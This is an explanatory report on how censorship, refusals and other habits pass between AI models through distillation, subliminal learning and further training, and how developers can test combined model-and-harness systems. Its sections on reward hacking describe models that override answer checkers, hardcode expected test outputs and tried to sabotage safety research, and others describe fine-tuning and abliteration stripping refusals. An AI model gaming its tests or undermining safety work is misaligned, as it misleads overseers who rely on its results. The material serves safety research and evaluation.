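ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity published a version that it said it had retrained to remove political censorship and pro-Beijing bias. To make this version, called R1 1776, Perplexity says it had experts list about 300 censored topics, then collected some 40,000 prompts on them in several languages and trained the model on factual answers.

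Building a training set like this is much cheaper than building a new model, but it requires people who know what the original model avoids. Colville and colleagues argue that most developers lack the time, money and knowledge of China to do it thoroughly.

Abliteration, a technique that takes less compute, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and removes it from the model. Colville and colleagues report that abliterated DeepSeek models still gave slanted answers. This may be because refusals make up only 2.7% of R1's censored answers, according to Naseh and colleagues, so a model can stop refusing and still keep most of its censorship.

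Censorship can also return after a developer has removed it. Colville and colleagues cite cases in which it came back when developers quantised a retrained model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory. This rounding could undo small changes made by retraining. If retraining moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and quantisation rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5. A developer therefore needs to test both the full model and the compressed version that customers will use.

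### Political habits in American models

Models from American labs also have political habits that a product could inherit. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a study in *Nature* that asked several models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2% of the time for Anthropic's Claude Opus and 84% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

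The researchers think that Chinese state media in the training data contributes to Beijing-friendly answers. To test this, they trained Llama 2 13B further on 6,400 state-scripted news items. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. A product developer could accidentally cause a similar shift by continuing pretraining on a large, unfiltered collection of Chinese web pages.

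Osmonbekov reports tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. On average, ten models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick wrote every protest flyer the testers requested about Donald Trump and none of the five about Xi Jinping. A product built on Maverick's weights might inherit that difference.

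In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in six languages. They also found some censorship in every group, mostly tailored to the audience in the maker's own country. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that Llama 3.1, like R1, refused political requests that showed hardly any harmful intent.

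These studies tested the labs' own models, so they do not show how much of Gemini's political caution reaches Siri, for example, or how much of Llama's reaches the many products built on it.

### What distillation copies

In distillation, the student learns to give each possible next token the same probability as the teacher does. A common measure of how far it is from doing so is:

loss = Σ_t Σ_v p_T(v) × ln(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

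Here p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v at position t in the text. The loss is zero when these probabilities are equal for every token at every position.

Suppose a user asks about Tiananmen Square. The teacher gives "Sorry" a 90% chance of being the first word and "In" (as in "In 1989") a 10% chance, while the student gives them 20% and 80%. The loss for that word is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If training moves the student to 60% and 40%, the loss falls to about 0.23, so reducing the loss makes the student more evasive.

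A company that buys answers over a network often gets only the teacher's text, without the probabilities. It can still train the student to make each word of that text more likely. With or without the probabilities, the loss does not distinguish useful skills from unwanted habits. But it covers only the text in the training set, so the choice of questions strongly affects what the student learns.

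DeepSeek's distilled models show that censorship can pass from one model to another through training on outputs. DeepSeek trained several existing Qwen and Llama models on text from R1. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), citing Naseh and colleagues, reports that R1's censorship transferred to models distilled from it. The Llama versions are stronger evidence, because the Qwen models may already have had similar censorship.

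Habits of reasoning can also pass into the product. *Where Did This Sentence Come from?* traced individual steps in the reasoning of distilled models and found that some came from the teacher, even on new problems.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model trained on another model's output can sometimes pick up a trait that appears nowhere in that text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed any output that contained anything except numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before the training.

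The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher model that had learned harmful behaviour from examples of insecure computer code. They also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output before training the student on it. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

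An invented model with two weights, a and b, shows how a student model can pick up a teacher's preference from training on something else. The model's number score is a + b, its liking for owls is a, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 0.4, which also raises its number score to 0.4. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and is trained only to match the teacher's number score. Both weights count equally toward that score, so training raises each to 0.2, and the student's liking for owls rises to 0.2 as well.

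Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this for very small training steps. Let Δ be the change that the teacher's training made to the shared starting weights, and δ the change that imitation makes to the student's. For a student that minimises the squared difference between the outputs:

Δ · δ is proportional to Σ_x |J(x)Δ|²

J(x) describes how the output for input x changes with each weight. The right-hand side is a sum of squares and can't be negative, so imitation never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. In the example, Δ is (0.4, 0), δ is (0.2, 0.2) and their dot product is 0.08.

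The proof requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. In an unrelated model, the weight changes that make the teacher like owls might have the opposite effect, so training on the teacher's numbers could make the student like owls less. The experiments are consistent with this condition. The trait generally failed to pass between different model families, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5, but it did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point.

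The theorem also covers only one tiny training step and doesn't predict how strong the trait will be after a full training run. Still, it means that a company's choice of starting model matters. Apple refined four of its models on Gemini's outputs. If those models also started from Gemini's weights, traits could have passed to them through answers that seem unrelated to those traits.

### Distilling DeepSeek into an American model

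CTGT, a company in San Francisco, tested whether censorship spreads in this hidden way. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to student models based on GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the work in a forum post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, under the username cgorlla.

The test used 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question about China with one about a similar subject elsewhere. For example, one pair covered the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, two famines under communist governments. Four AI models from different labs scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched human scores on a sample of 96. Comparing the scores within each pair separates reluctance about China from general caution.

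DeepSeek's average gap on the main political questions was 45.45 points. Every student stayed within one point of the GPT-OSS model it started from. In one example from *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026), DeepSeek answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the student answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

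Readers of the forum post objected that the result was obvious, because the training data contained nothing sensitive about China. Gorlla replied that this was deliberate, to test whether the trait would pass through unrelated data. Subliminal learning research would predict this result for a teacher and student with different starting weights. The result is useful evidence for a bank that wants to distil a narrow skill from a Chinese model into an American one.

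This result doesn't extend to broader distillation, where the teacher also answers questions about history and politics. R1's distilled models may have inherited censorship because DeepSeek trained them on a wider range of text. CTGT plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Chinese base model such as Qwen, a pairing that Gorlla considers more likely to pass on the censorship.

Albergotti's headline overstates the experiment's result. CTGT began with an American model that didn't have DeepSeek's censorship, so the experiment isn't evidence that a company can easily remove that censorship from Chinese weights.

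CTGT also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells distilled models to financial firms and other regulated businesses, some of which have hesitated to use models derived from Chinese ones. Albergotti reports that CTGT does not use Chinese models in the products it sells, but the company still benefits if customers worry less about distillation. It has published its questions, scoring rules and code, so others can repeat the test.

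### When a model's ancestry is unknown

All these studies began with a known parent or teacher, but a buyer may not know what a model came from. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution* (2026) notes that the websites where developers share models often have no effective way to verify ancestry. Labels can also obscure a model's origin. Ito and Takaguchi found that a Japanese government programme had registered some models built on Chinese weights as "domestic base models".

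A model occasionally identifies itself as another lab's. ABEJA's model once named Alibaba Cloud as its developer, which was fair evidence of its origin because Alibaba did make its base model. But a model can also learn to call itself ChatGPT from the many chatbot conversations posted online, even if its developer never distilled anything from OpenAI. A developer can also train a model to use a new name without changing its other habits, so a correct name does not prove that the model is independent of other labs' models.

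*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* estimates how much distillation has taken place from contradictions in what models say about their identity and from similarities between models' answers. It found high levels in most well-known models, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions, and higher levels in base models than in post-trained ones. The result for base models is a reason for caution. They learn mainly from large text collections, so the method may be picking up chatbot text from the web as well as deliberate copying.

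Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, in this case training on Claude's outputs without permission, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the US Congress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information to detect the practice. The short report includes no reply from the accused labs, which compete with their accusers.

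If Anthropic's allegation about Moonshot is right, some of Claude's habits may have passed to Kimi, and then to Cursor's Composer 2 through Kimi's weights. The allegation doesn't establish which habits. A million answers to programming questions could teach a student model how Claude plans a code fix but very little about how it handles a request for medical advice. Hidden transfer is also unlikely if Anthropic and Moonshot trained their models from different starting weights, as separate labs normally do. Moonshot and Cursor also did further training, which could have overwritten any habits Kimi had learned from Claude.

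Better detection would settle part of the dispute. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found it very hard to identify a model's teacher from the model alone, but they could do it by looking for what had changed since an earlier version from the same line. An outsider could try this when a lab publishes the weights of successive versions, but not on a closed model.

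Even if a product's teacher or parent model were confirmed, we would not know what the product had inherited from it. The four Japanese models that Ito and Takaguchi studied were all known to come from Qwen, but the share of questions each avoided ranged from none to more than a third.

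## Does the original safety training survive further training?

Safety training often only partly survives further training. Researchers have repeatedly found that a model refuses fewer harmful requests after training on new data, even when that data contains nothing harmful. The loss ranges from almost nothing to most of the model's refusals, depending on the model, the data and the training method.

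### Why further training can weaken refusals

A product developer's training rewards the product's tasks. When a company trains a coding assistant by reinforcement learning, it changes the weights to increase:

E[r(x, y)]

Here x is a request, y is the answer the model writes and r is the reward, such as 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. E is the average over many requests and answers. Nothing in this formula protects refusals, so the training favours a change to the weights that produces better code even if it also weakens refusals.

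Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, has the same weakness. It reduces:

loss = −Σ_t ln p(y_t | x, y_<t)

In this formula, p is the probability that the model assigns to token y_t of the example answer, given the request and the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the example answers. If these are all helpful answers to ordinary requests, the training teaches the model to comply but gives it no examples of refusing.

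The developer can mix in examples of refusals. It can also add a drift penalty, which makes it costly for the model to move away from the original:

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π_new ‖ π_original)

The first term is the same average reward as before. In the second, π_new and π_original are the probabilities that the new and original models give to each possible answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between them in the same way as the distillation loss. The number β sets how strongly the new model is penalised for drifting from the original.

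Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that if training with the penalty reaches the best possible result, the new model gives each possible answer its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so the probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose the original model refuses 90% of the time when a user asks for a script that scans a company's network for weak points. The developer considers this a normal security task, so its training gives a reward of 1 for a finished script and 0 for a refusal.

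| β | Refusals after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% |

A weak penalty therefore does little to protect a refusal that the rewards discourage. But if refusing and complying earned the same reward, the model would still refuse 90% of the time, whatever β was. Cho and colleagues prove more generally that when safety and task success are statistically independent, the best possible result leaves safety unchanged.

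Developers normally calculate the penalty on their own training requests. If those are all about code, the penalty does not directly measure changes in how the model answers a question about poisons. And if a developer uses a copy saved after continued pretraining as the "original", the penalty will preserve only the refusals that survived that stage.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and had GPT-4 rate the replies. The share of replies with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Safety weakened more consistently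 for malware and fraud requests than for most other categories.

Newer models have shown the same weakness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports experiments that fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 on only 100 harmless examples. Two versions of Llama 3 with extra safety training initially answered none of the harmful test requests. After fine-tuning, the version with less of this training answered 85.7% of them and the version with more answered 59.6%. Safety seems unusually fragile, rather than just subject to general forgetting, because other recently learned abilities, such as answering science questions, declined much less.

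Fine-tuning on maths and code has had similar effects on Llama 2 and Mistral, according to *Unforgotten Safety* (2025).

*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a coding product. The researchers fine-tuned five models on harmless examples of an agent solving problems by writing code, then tested them on harmful coding tasks, such as deleting critical system files.

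| Model | Harmful tasks completed, before (%) | After (%) | Harmful tasks refused, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.1 | 42.0 | 40.1 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.2 | 77.8 | 19.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.4 | 66.1 | 15.2 | 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 63.3 | 72.4 | 13.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3 | 86.0 | 6.0 | 3.1 |

After this training, every model completed more harmful tasks, partly because it refused less often and partly because it had become more skilled. Gemini's completion rate on harmful tasks rose by 27.6 percentage points, while its refusal rate fell by 16.7 points. GPT-4o-mini's completion rate rose by 11.9 points and its refusal rate fell by 3.1 points, so most of its increase probably came from greater skill. This is still a problem for a product developer, whose users would get a more capable agent with slightly weaker refusals.

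Results can also vary between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five models fine-tuned in the same way and found that randomness in training alone changed how harmful their answers were. After harmless fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini still refused most harmful requests, but some of the answers it did give became more toxic, including one that threatened to kill the user for voting.

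### Reinforcement learning may do less damage

Cho and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with automatic checks, such as whether a maths answer is correct or a program runs, damaged safety much less than supervised fine-tuning on maths did. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 points after the reinforcement learning but rose by 24.75 points after the fine-tuning. All the models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

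The average hides some differences. The table shows results from the largest of the five safety tests, which has 1,000 harmful prompts.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths (two versions) | 62.6 | 52.6 and 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 14.3 | 17.1 |
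| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning, maths (two versions) | 9.9 | 27.5 and 50.3 |

The biggest improvements came from a maths model that answered most harmful requests to begin with. The instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what a product developer would start from, stayed about the same or became somewhat less safe. The 32B model's increase of 5.8 points is too large to be sampling error alone, although it hardly changed on the four smaller tests. Reinforcement learning still did far less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but other groups trained the two supervised models on their own data, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

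The drift penalty probably doesn't explain it either, because Cho and colleagues set β between 0.0001 and 0.001, far below the values in the network-scanning example. A more likely reason is that school maths has little to do with harmful requests, so the training didn't reward the model for answering them. A coding product's training may include security tasks that the original model sometimes refuses, and rewarding the model for completing those could weaken its refusals more.

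### The first few words of a reply

Safety training is easy to damage partly because it mostly affects how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

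The probability of a harmful reply can be split into two parts:

p(harmful reply) = p(agreeing opening) × p(harmful continuation after that opening)

Suppose that after safety training, a model has only a 0.1% chance of opening its reply to a harmful request with agreement, but still has a 90% chance of continuing harmfully once it has agreed. It then gives a harmful reply 0.09% of the time. If later training on helpful examples raises the chance of an agreeing opening to 20%, the rate of harmful replies rises to 18%, even though the chance of continuing harmfully after agreeing hasn't changed.

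Hahm and colleagues saw this kind of change in their agents. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals in their web-browsing test began with "I cannot". After fine-tuning, the agent was much more likely to begin its reply to a harmful request with words that start carrying out a task.

A model that has lost its safe behaviour through further training may still recognise harmful requests. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes three models that mostly complied with harmful requests after deliberately harmful training. Researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the models' internal signals. Given one harmful and one harmless request, the probe picked out the harmful one more than 97% of the time. The models had kept the information but no longer used it to refuse. Choudhary and colleagues found roughly the reverse in merged models, which kept refusing but lost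 their ability to grade harm.

If what a model learned in safety training survives further training, developers may be able to use it again. In a chat, a marker normally opens the assistant's turn. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when software inserts this marker partway through a reply, the model's internal signals at that point clearly show whether the reply is harmful. A product could use those signals to stop a harmful reply after it has started.

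Other researchers have tried to extend the effect of safety training further into the reply. In 2024 Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples in which a reply starts to comply with a harmful request and then turns into a refusal. When a reply began with five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time and the retrained model 2.8%. The retrained model also lost less safety when later fine-tuned on harmless data. The retraining slightly lowered the model's score on a test of general helpfulness, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

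*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that safety training in stages suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as a standard method, including well beyond the opening words. An upstream lab that trains its model this way could give product developers a model whose safety training better survives further training.

### How narrow training can change a model widely

Some training does more than weaken refusals. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws, and found that the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Cloud and colleagues used the same kind of training to create the harmful teacher in their subliminal learning experiments.

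According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear when the models learned from secure code, or from insecure code presented as educational. The educational examples also contained flawed code, so the effect depended on whether the assistant had a good reason to write it.

A possible explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and post-training selects a helpful assistant from among them. Training the model to secretly give users dangerous code may make a malicious character more likely in every conversation, because such a character would behave that way. Training it to write flawed code for a security class may not have this effect, because the request gives the assistant a harmless reason to write the code.

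*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports a similar effect. The researchers fine-tuned a model to give bad medical advice, then tested it on medicine and other subjects, using scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Its scores fell at least as much outside medicine as within it. They dropped by 0.35 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, by 0.36 on a general misalignment test, and by 0.46 on questions about alignment.

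These experiments used deliberately harmful data. They show that a narrow change can spread, but not how often ordinary product training causes this.

### When a coding model learns to cheat

Reward hacking is a more realistic route, because a model can learn it without anyone providing bad examples. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models factual information about reward hacks during pretraining, then trained them by reinforcement learning in exploitable coding environments. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that the models reliably learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, the models began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research.

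The timing suggests that learning to cheat caused the wider change, though both could have a shared cause. MacDiarmid and colleagues found better evidence when they tested a remedy: changing the training instructions to effectively permit the cheating reduced the wider misbehaviour. This fits the comparison between malicious and educational code, since the same action seems to do less damage when the model learns it as something the user allows.

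*Countdown-Code* (2026) measured a narrower kind of spread. Researchers trained models on number puzzles where the model could cheat by overriding the program that checked its answers. They then tested the models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of solutions that appeared to exploit the tests rose from 4% to 41%. In these solutions, the model used a different trick, writing the expected answers to the visible tests into its code instead of solving the problem. It had learned a general tendency to cheat rather than one technique. The study did not find that the model had become deceptive or hostile in other situations.

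### How similar is a coding product's training?

As in Anthropic's experiment, Composer 2.5 found ways to exploit some of its coding tasks during Cursor's training. But Anthropic had taught its models about reward hacks beforehand and left the exploits in place to study them, whereas Cursor monitored its training to catch exploits.

These differences reduce the risk but do not remove it. A coding model may learn about reward hacks from ordinary pretraining, because programmers discuss them online. Any exploit the monitoring misses still earns a reward, so training encourages the model to repeat it.

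Betley's experiment is less like normal product development. Large collections of real code contain accidental security flaws, but Betley and colleagues built their dataset around such flaws and had the assistant offer them to users without a warning. Developers also usually reward code that works. Training on secure code had no effect, so good code does not seem to cause emergent misalignment by itself.

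Which study of lost refusals most closely matches Composer 2 depends on the stage of training. The experiments by Hahm and colleagues resemble the short stage in which Cursor trained the model on example coding tasks. The training studied by Cho and colleagues resembles Cursor's reinforcement learning, although Cursor also rewarded qualities such as communication and coding style. Neither study included a long stage of continued pretraining like Cursor's. The open-weight models in the two studies have 7 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K2.5, so the percentages may not apply to Composer 2.

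### Protecting refusals during training

Mixing safety examples into the new training data is the simplest protection. In 2023, Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo's Alpaca training, and the share of replies with the worst rating fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. The share was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000. The original model's rate was 5.5%, so the examples reversed less than half of the increase. The recovery may have been partial because the examples taught the model only by imitation, whereas OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning.

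A drift penalty can do better if it protects the right part of the reply. The 2024 study by Qi and colleagues applied a strong penalty to the first five tokens and a weak one to the rest. Their method multiplies the usual training signal for each token by:

w_t = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_original)^β_t)

At the start, the new and original models give the token the same probability, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds normally. If training makes a token ten times as likely as in the original model, the weight falls to about 0.02 with β_t = 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, and training almost stops raising its probability. With β_t = 0.1, the setting for later tokens, the weight is still 0.89.

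The next table shows the results after harmless fine-tuning. A higher task score is better.

| Model and task | Harmful replies at the start (%) | After ordinary training (%) | With the penalty (%) | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, summarising conversations | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 2, database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
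| Llama 2, school maths | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1.1, summarising conversations | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemma 1.1, database queries | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 1.1, school maths | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 63.3 | 63.6 |

In the first two tasks, the penalty prevented most of the damage to Llama 2's safety with little loss of task improvement. In maths, Llama 2 improved about a quarter less than under ordinary training, for a small gain in safety. Gemma hardly needed the penalty, because its safety barely changed under ordinary training. A developer can't assume that a method's safety benefit will justify the lost improvement for every base model, or that further training will weaken every base model's safety equally.

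Choosing the training data carefully can also help. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that harmless examples differ in how much they weaken safety. *DataShield* (2026) scores each example by how far it pushes the model's internal signals towards compliance. Models trained only on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples were safer on several tests than the instruction-tuned models they started from. However, the developer has to discard high-scoring examples, some of which may be useful for the product.

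Developers can also repair a model's safety after product training, by giving it more safety training or by merging in safer weights, as SafeMERGE does. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch that needs no training, for organisations that reuse a fine-tuned model without knowing exactly how its maker trained it.

Hahm and colleagues changed how each reply from their open models began, without changing the models' weights. Starting every reply with "I can't" made Llama refuse all the harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless coding tasks fell from 84.3% to 46.8%. They then had another model write and test 100 alternative openings to find one that discouraged harmful actions without hindering normal work. The chosen opening raised refusals of harmful coding tasks by an average of 44.6 percentage points and reduced success on harmless ones by only 1.8%.

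Separate filters don't depend on the model's own refusals, so further training can't weaken them. Their quality varies a lot. In 2023 Qi and colleagues tested several tools on 100 plainly harmful instructions. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17 and another widely used tool flagged 4, while GPT-4, given a detailed set of rules, flagged all 100. But running a large model on every request is expensive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also notes that anyone who holds the weights can easily switch off an external filter. A filter that an upstream lab publishes alongside its model therefore protects users only if the product developer keeps it running.

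The upstream lab can remove dangerous material before pretraining so that the model never learns it, a safeguard that can survive more of the later training. Casper and colleagues report that this has worked for whole technical fields, such as parts of biology, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. In one project, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering would be hard to apply to a coding model, because defending software requires much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

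### Can a product developer improve on the original?

Further training can also make a model safer than the upstream lab left it. The researchers who extended Llama 2's safety training beyond the opening words of its responses worked mostly at universities, and all they needed from Meta was the published weights. Some models have plenty of room for improvement in safety, including the DeepSeek models that NIST tested.

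The broadest evidence comes from Jagadeesh and colleagues, who replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded honesty, caution, fairness and similar traits. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, this model did better on 44 of 53 safety and benefit tests and significantly worse on three. Its average gain was 9.1 points across all 53 tests and 3.6 points on the 16 drawn from real use.

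The improvement also extended to coding. A version trained only on health conversations scored 40.0% for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks, compared with 13.6% for the model with ordinary training. The main version scored 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, up from 23.4%, so the safety training did not weaken its programming. The training did make the model more cautious, and it refused 2.7% of requests in everyday chats instead of 1.5%.

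The new model was also harder to damage. When the researchers fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice, its score on the general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the model in the earlier experiment. But the earlier model had not been through reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection.

OpenAI ran this study on its own models. To do the same, a product developer would need the model's weights, a large training system and a reliable way to judge answers. The developer would also have to reward safety explicitly. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they compared.

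## How can a combined system be tested, and what have developers published?

When a developer retrains another lab's model and runs it in a new harness, either change can affect how often the product helps with harmful requests, and each can alter the effect of the other. Testing the parts separately can therefore miss some of the risk.

### The four-way comparison

To separate these effects, a tester can run the original weights and the further-trained weights in both the original harness and the product's harness. All four set-ups get the same harmful requests, and the tester counts how many each one carries out. Here is an invented example:

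| | Original harness | Product harness |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2% | 5% |
| Further-trained weights | 6% | 12% |

Changing only the harness adds 3 percentage points, and changing only the weights adds 4. If the two effects simply added up, the finished product would carry out 2 + 3 + 4 = 9% of harmful requests. It carries out 12%, so the other 3 points come from the interaction between the new weights and the new harness:

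interaction = 12 − 5 − 6 + 2 = 3 points

The upstream lab sees only the 2% when it tests its model in its own harness. The product developer might test its harness with the original model (5%) and its new weights in the original harness (6%), and still not expect 12% when the two are combined. If it tests only the finished product, it finds the 12% but cannot tell what caused it.

Coding agents could plausibly show such an interaction. Hahm and colleagues found that fine-tuned agents were more likely to begin their reply to a harmful request by starting the task. In a chat window, this might produce a few lines of text, but in a harness that runs commands without user approval, it could lead directly to a harmful action.

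The comparison also shows that the effect of retraining depends on the harness. Retraining adds 4 points in the original harness and 7 in the product's. A developer deciding whether to release the new weights should look at the 7-point gain, because its customers use the product's harness.

Whether the harness and the training interact depends partly on the scale used. In ratios, the harness multiplies the harmful rate by 2.5 and the training multiplies it by 3, so together they would be expected to produce a rate of 15%, more than the actual 12%. Percentage points are more useful here because they show how many extra harmful requests the product will carry out.

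A tester would have to switch the harness's instructions, tools and filters separately to find out which matters most. With the weights as a fourth factor, that makes 2⁴ = 16 set-ups.

### How many requests does a test need?

Small differences take many requests to detect. For a comparison of two set-ups, a standard approximation is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n is the number of requests for each set-up, and p₁ and p₂ are the true harmful rates. This n gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. For the interaction, the bracket contains all four rates and the denominator is the square of the interaction.

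| Effect in the example | Size (points) | Requests for each set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Both changes together | 10 | About 100 |
| Training alone | 4 | About 370 |
| Harness alone | 3 | About 590 |
| Interaction | 3 | About 2,000 |

The interaction is as large as the harness effect, but measuring it takes more than three times as many requests because the estimate combines the random error in four rates instead of two. With 500 requests for each set-up, the tester's estimate would be 3 points, give or take about 4, which is too imprecise to show that an interaction exists.

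The formula assumes that results are independent. Repeating one request 20 times gives less information than making 20 different requests. Using the same requests in all four set-ups usually helps, because it removes some of the variation caused by differences in difficulty.

A perfect score is also strong evidence only if the test is large. If a model carries out none of 300 harmful requests, the true rate at which it carries out such requests could still be about 1%.

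### What Cursor published about Composer 2

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists five tests of behaviour, in addition to its tests of programming ability:

- how the model handles ambiguous requests
- whether it follows instructions from the system and the user
- whether it leaves code alone when a user only asks a question
- the quality of its code and comments
- how it copes with interruptions and feedback partway through a job

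Some of these bear on safety, since an agent that edits files without permission can do damage even if nobody wants it to. But Cursor gives no results for any of the five. It also reports no tests of honesty or responses to harmful requests, either in the main text or in the appendices, which cover the choice of base model and examples of CursorBench tasks. Cursor may have run such tests without publishing them.

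A footnote about rival models does mention refusals. OpenAI's safety filters blocked five Terminal-Bench tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Cursor scored these as failures. This scoring is reasonable in a test of what customers can get done, but it favours models with weaker safeguards.

For programming ability, Cursor published three of the four results that the comparison needs. These are the scores on SWE-bench Multilingual:

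| | Moonshot's set-up | Cursor's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.0% | 65.1% |
| Composer 2 | Not published | 73.7% |

Composer 2's missing score in Moonshot's set-up would show how much of its improvement depends on Cursor's harness. If the training helped equally in both set-ups, Composer 2 would score about 81.6% (73.0 + 8.6) in Moonshot's. If the model had only learned to use Cursor's harness, it would score about 73%.

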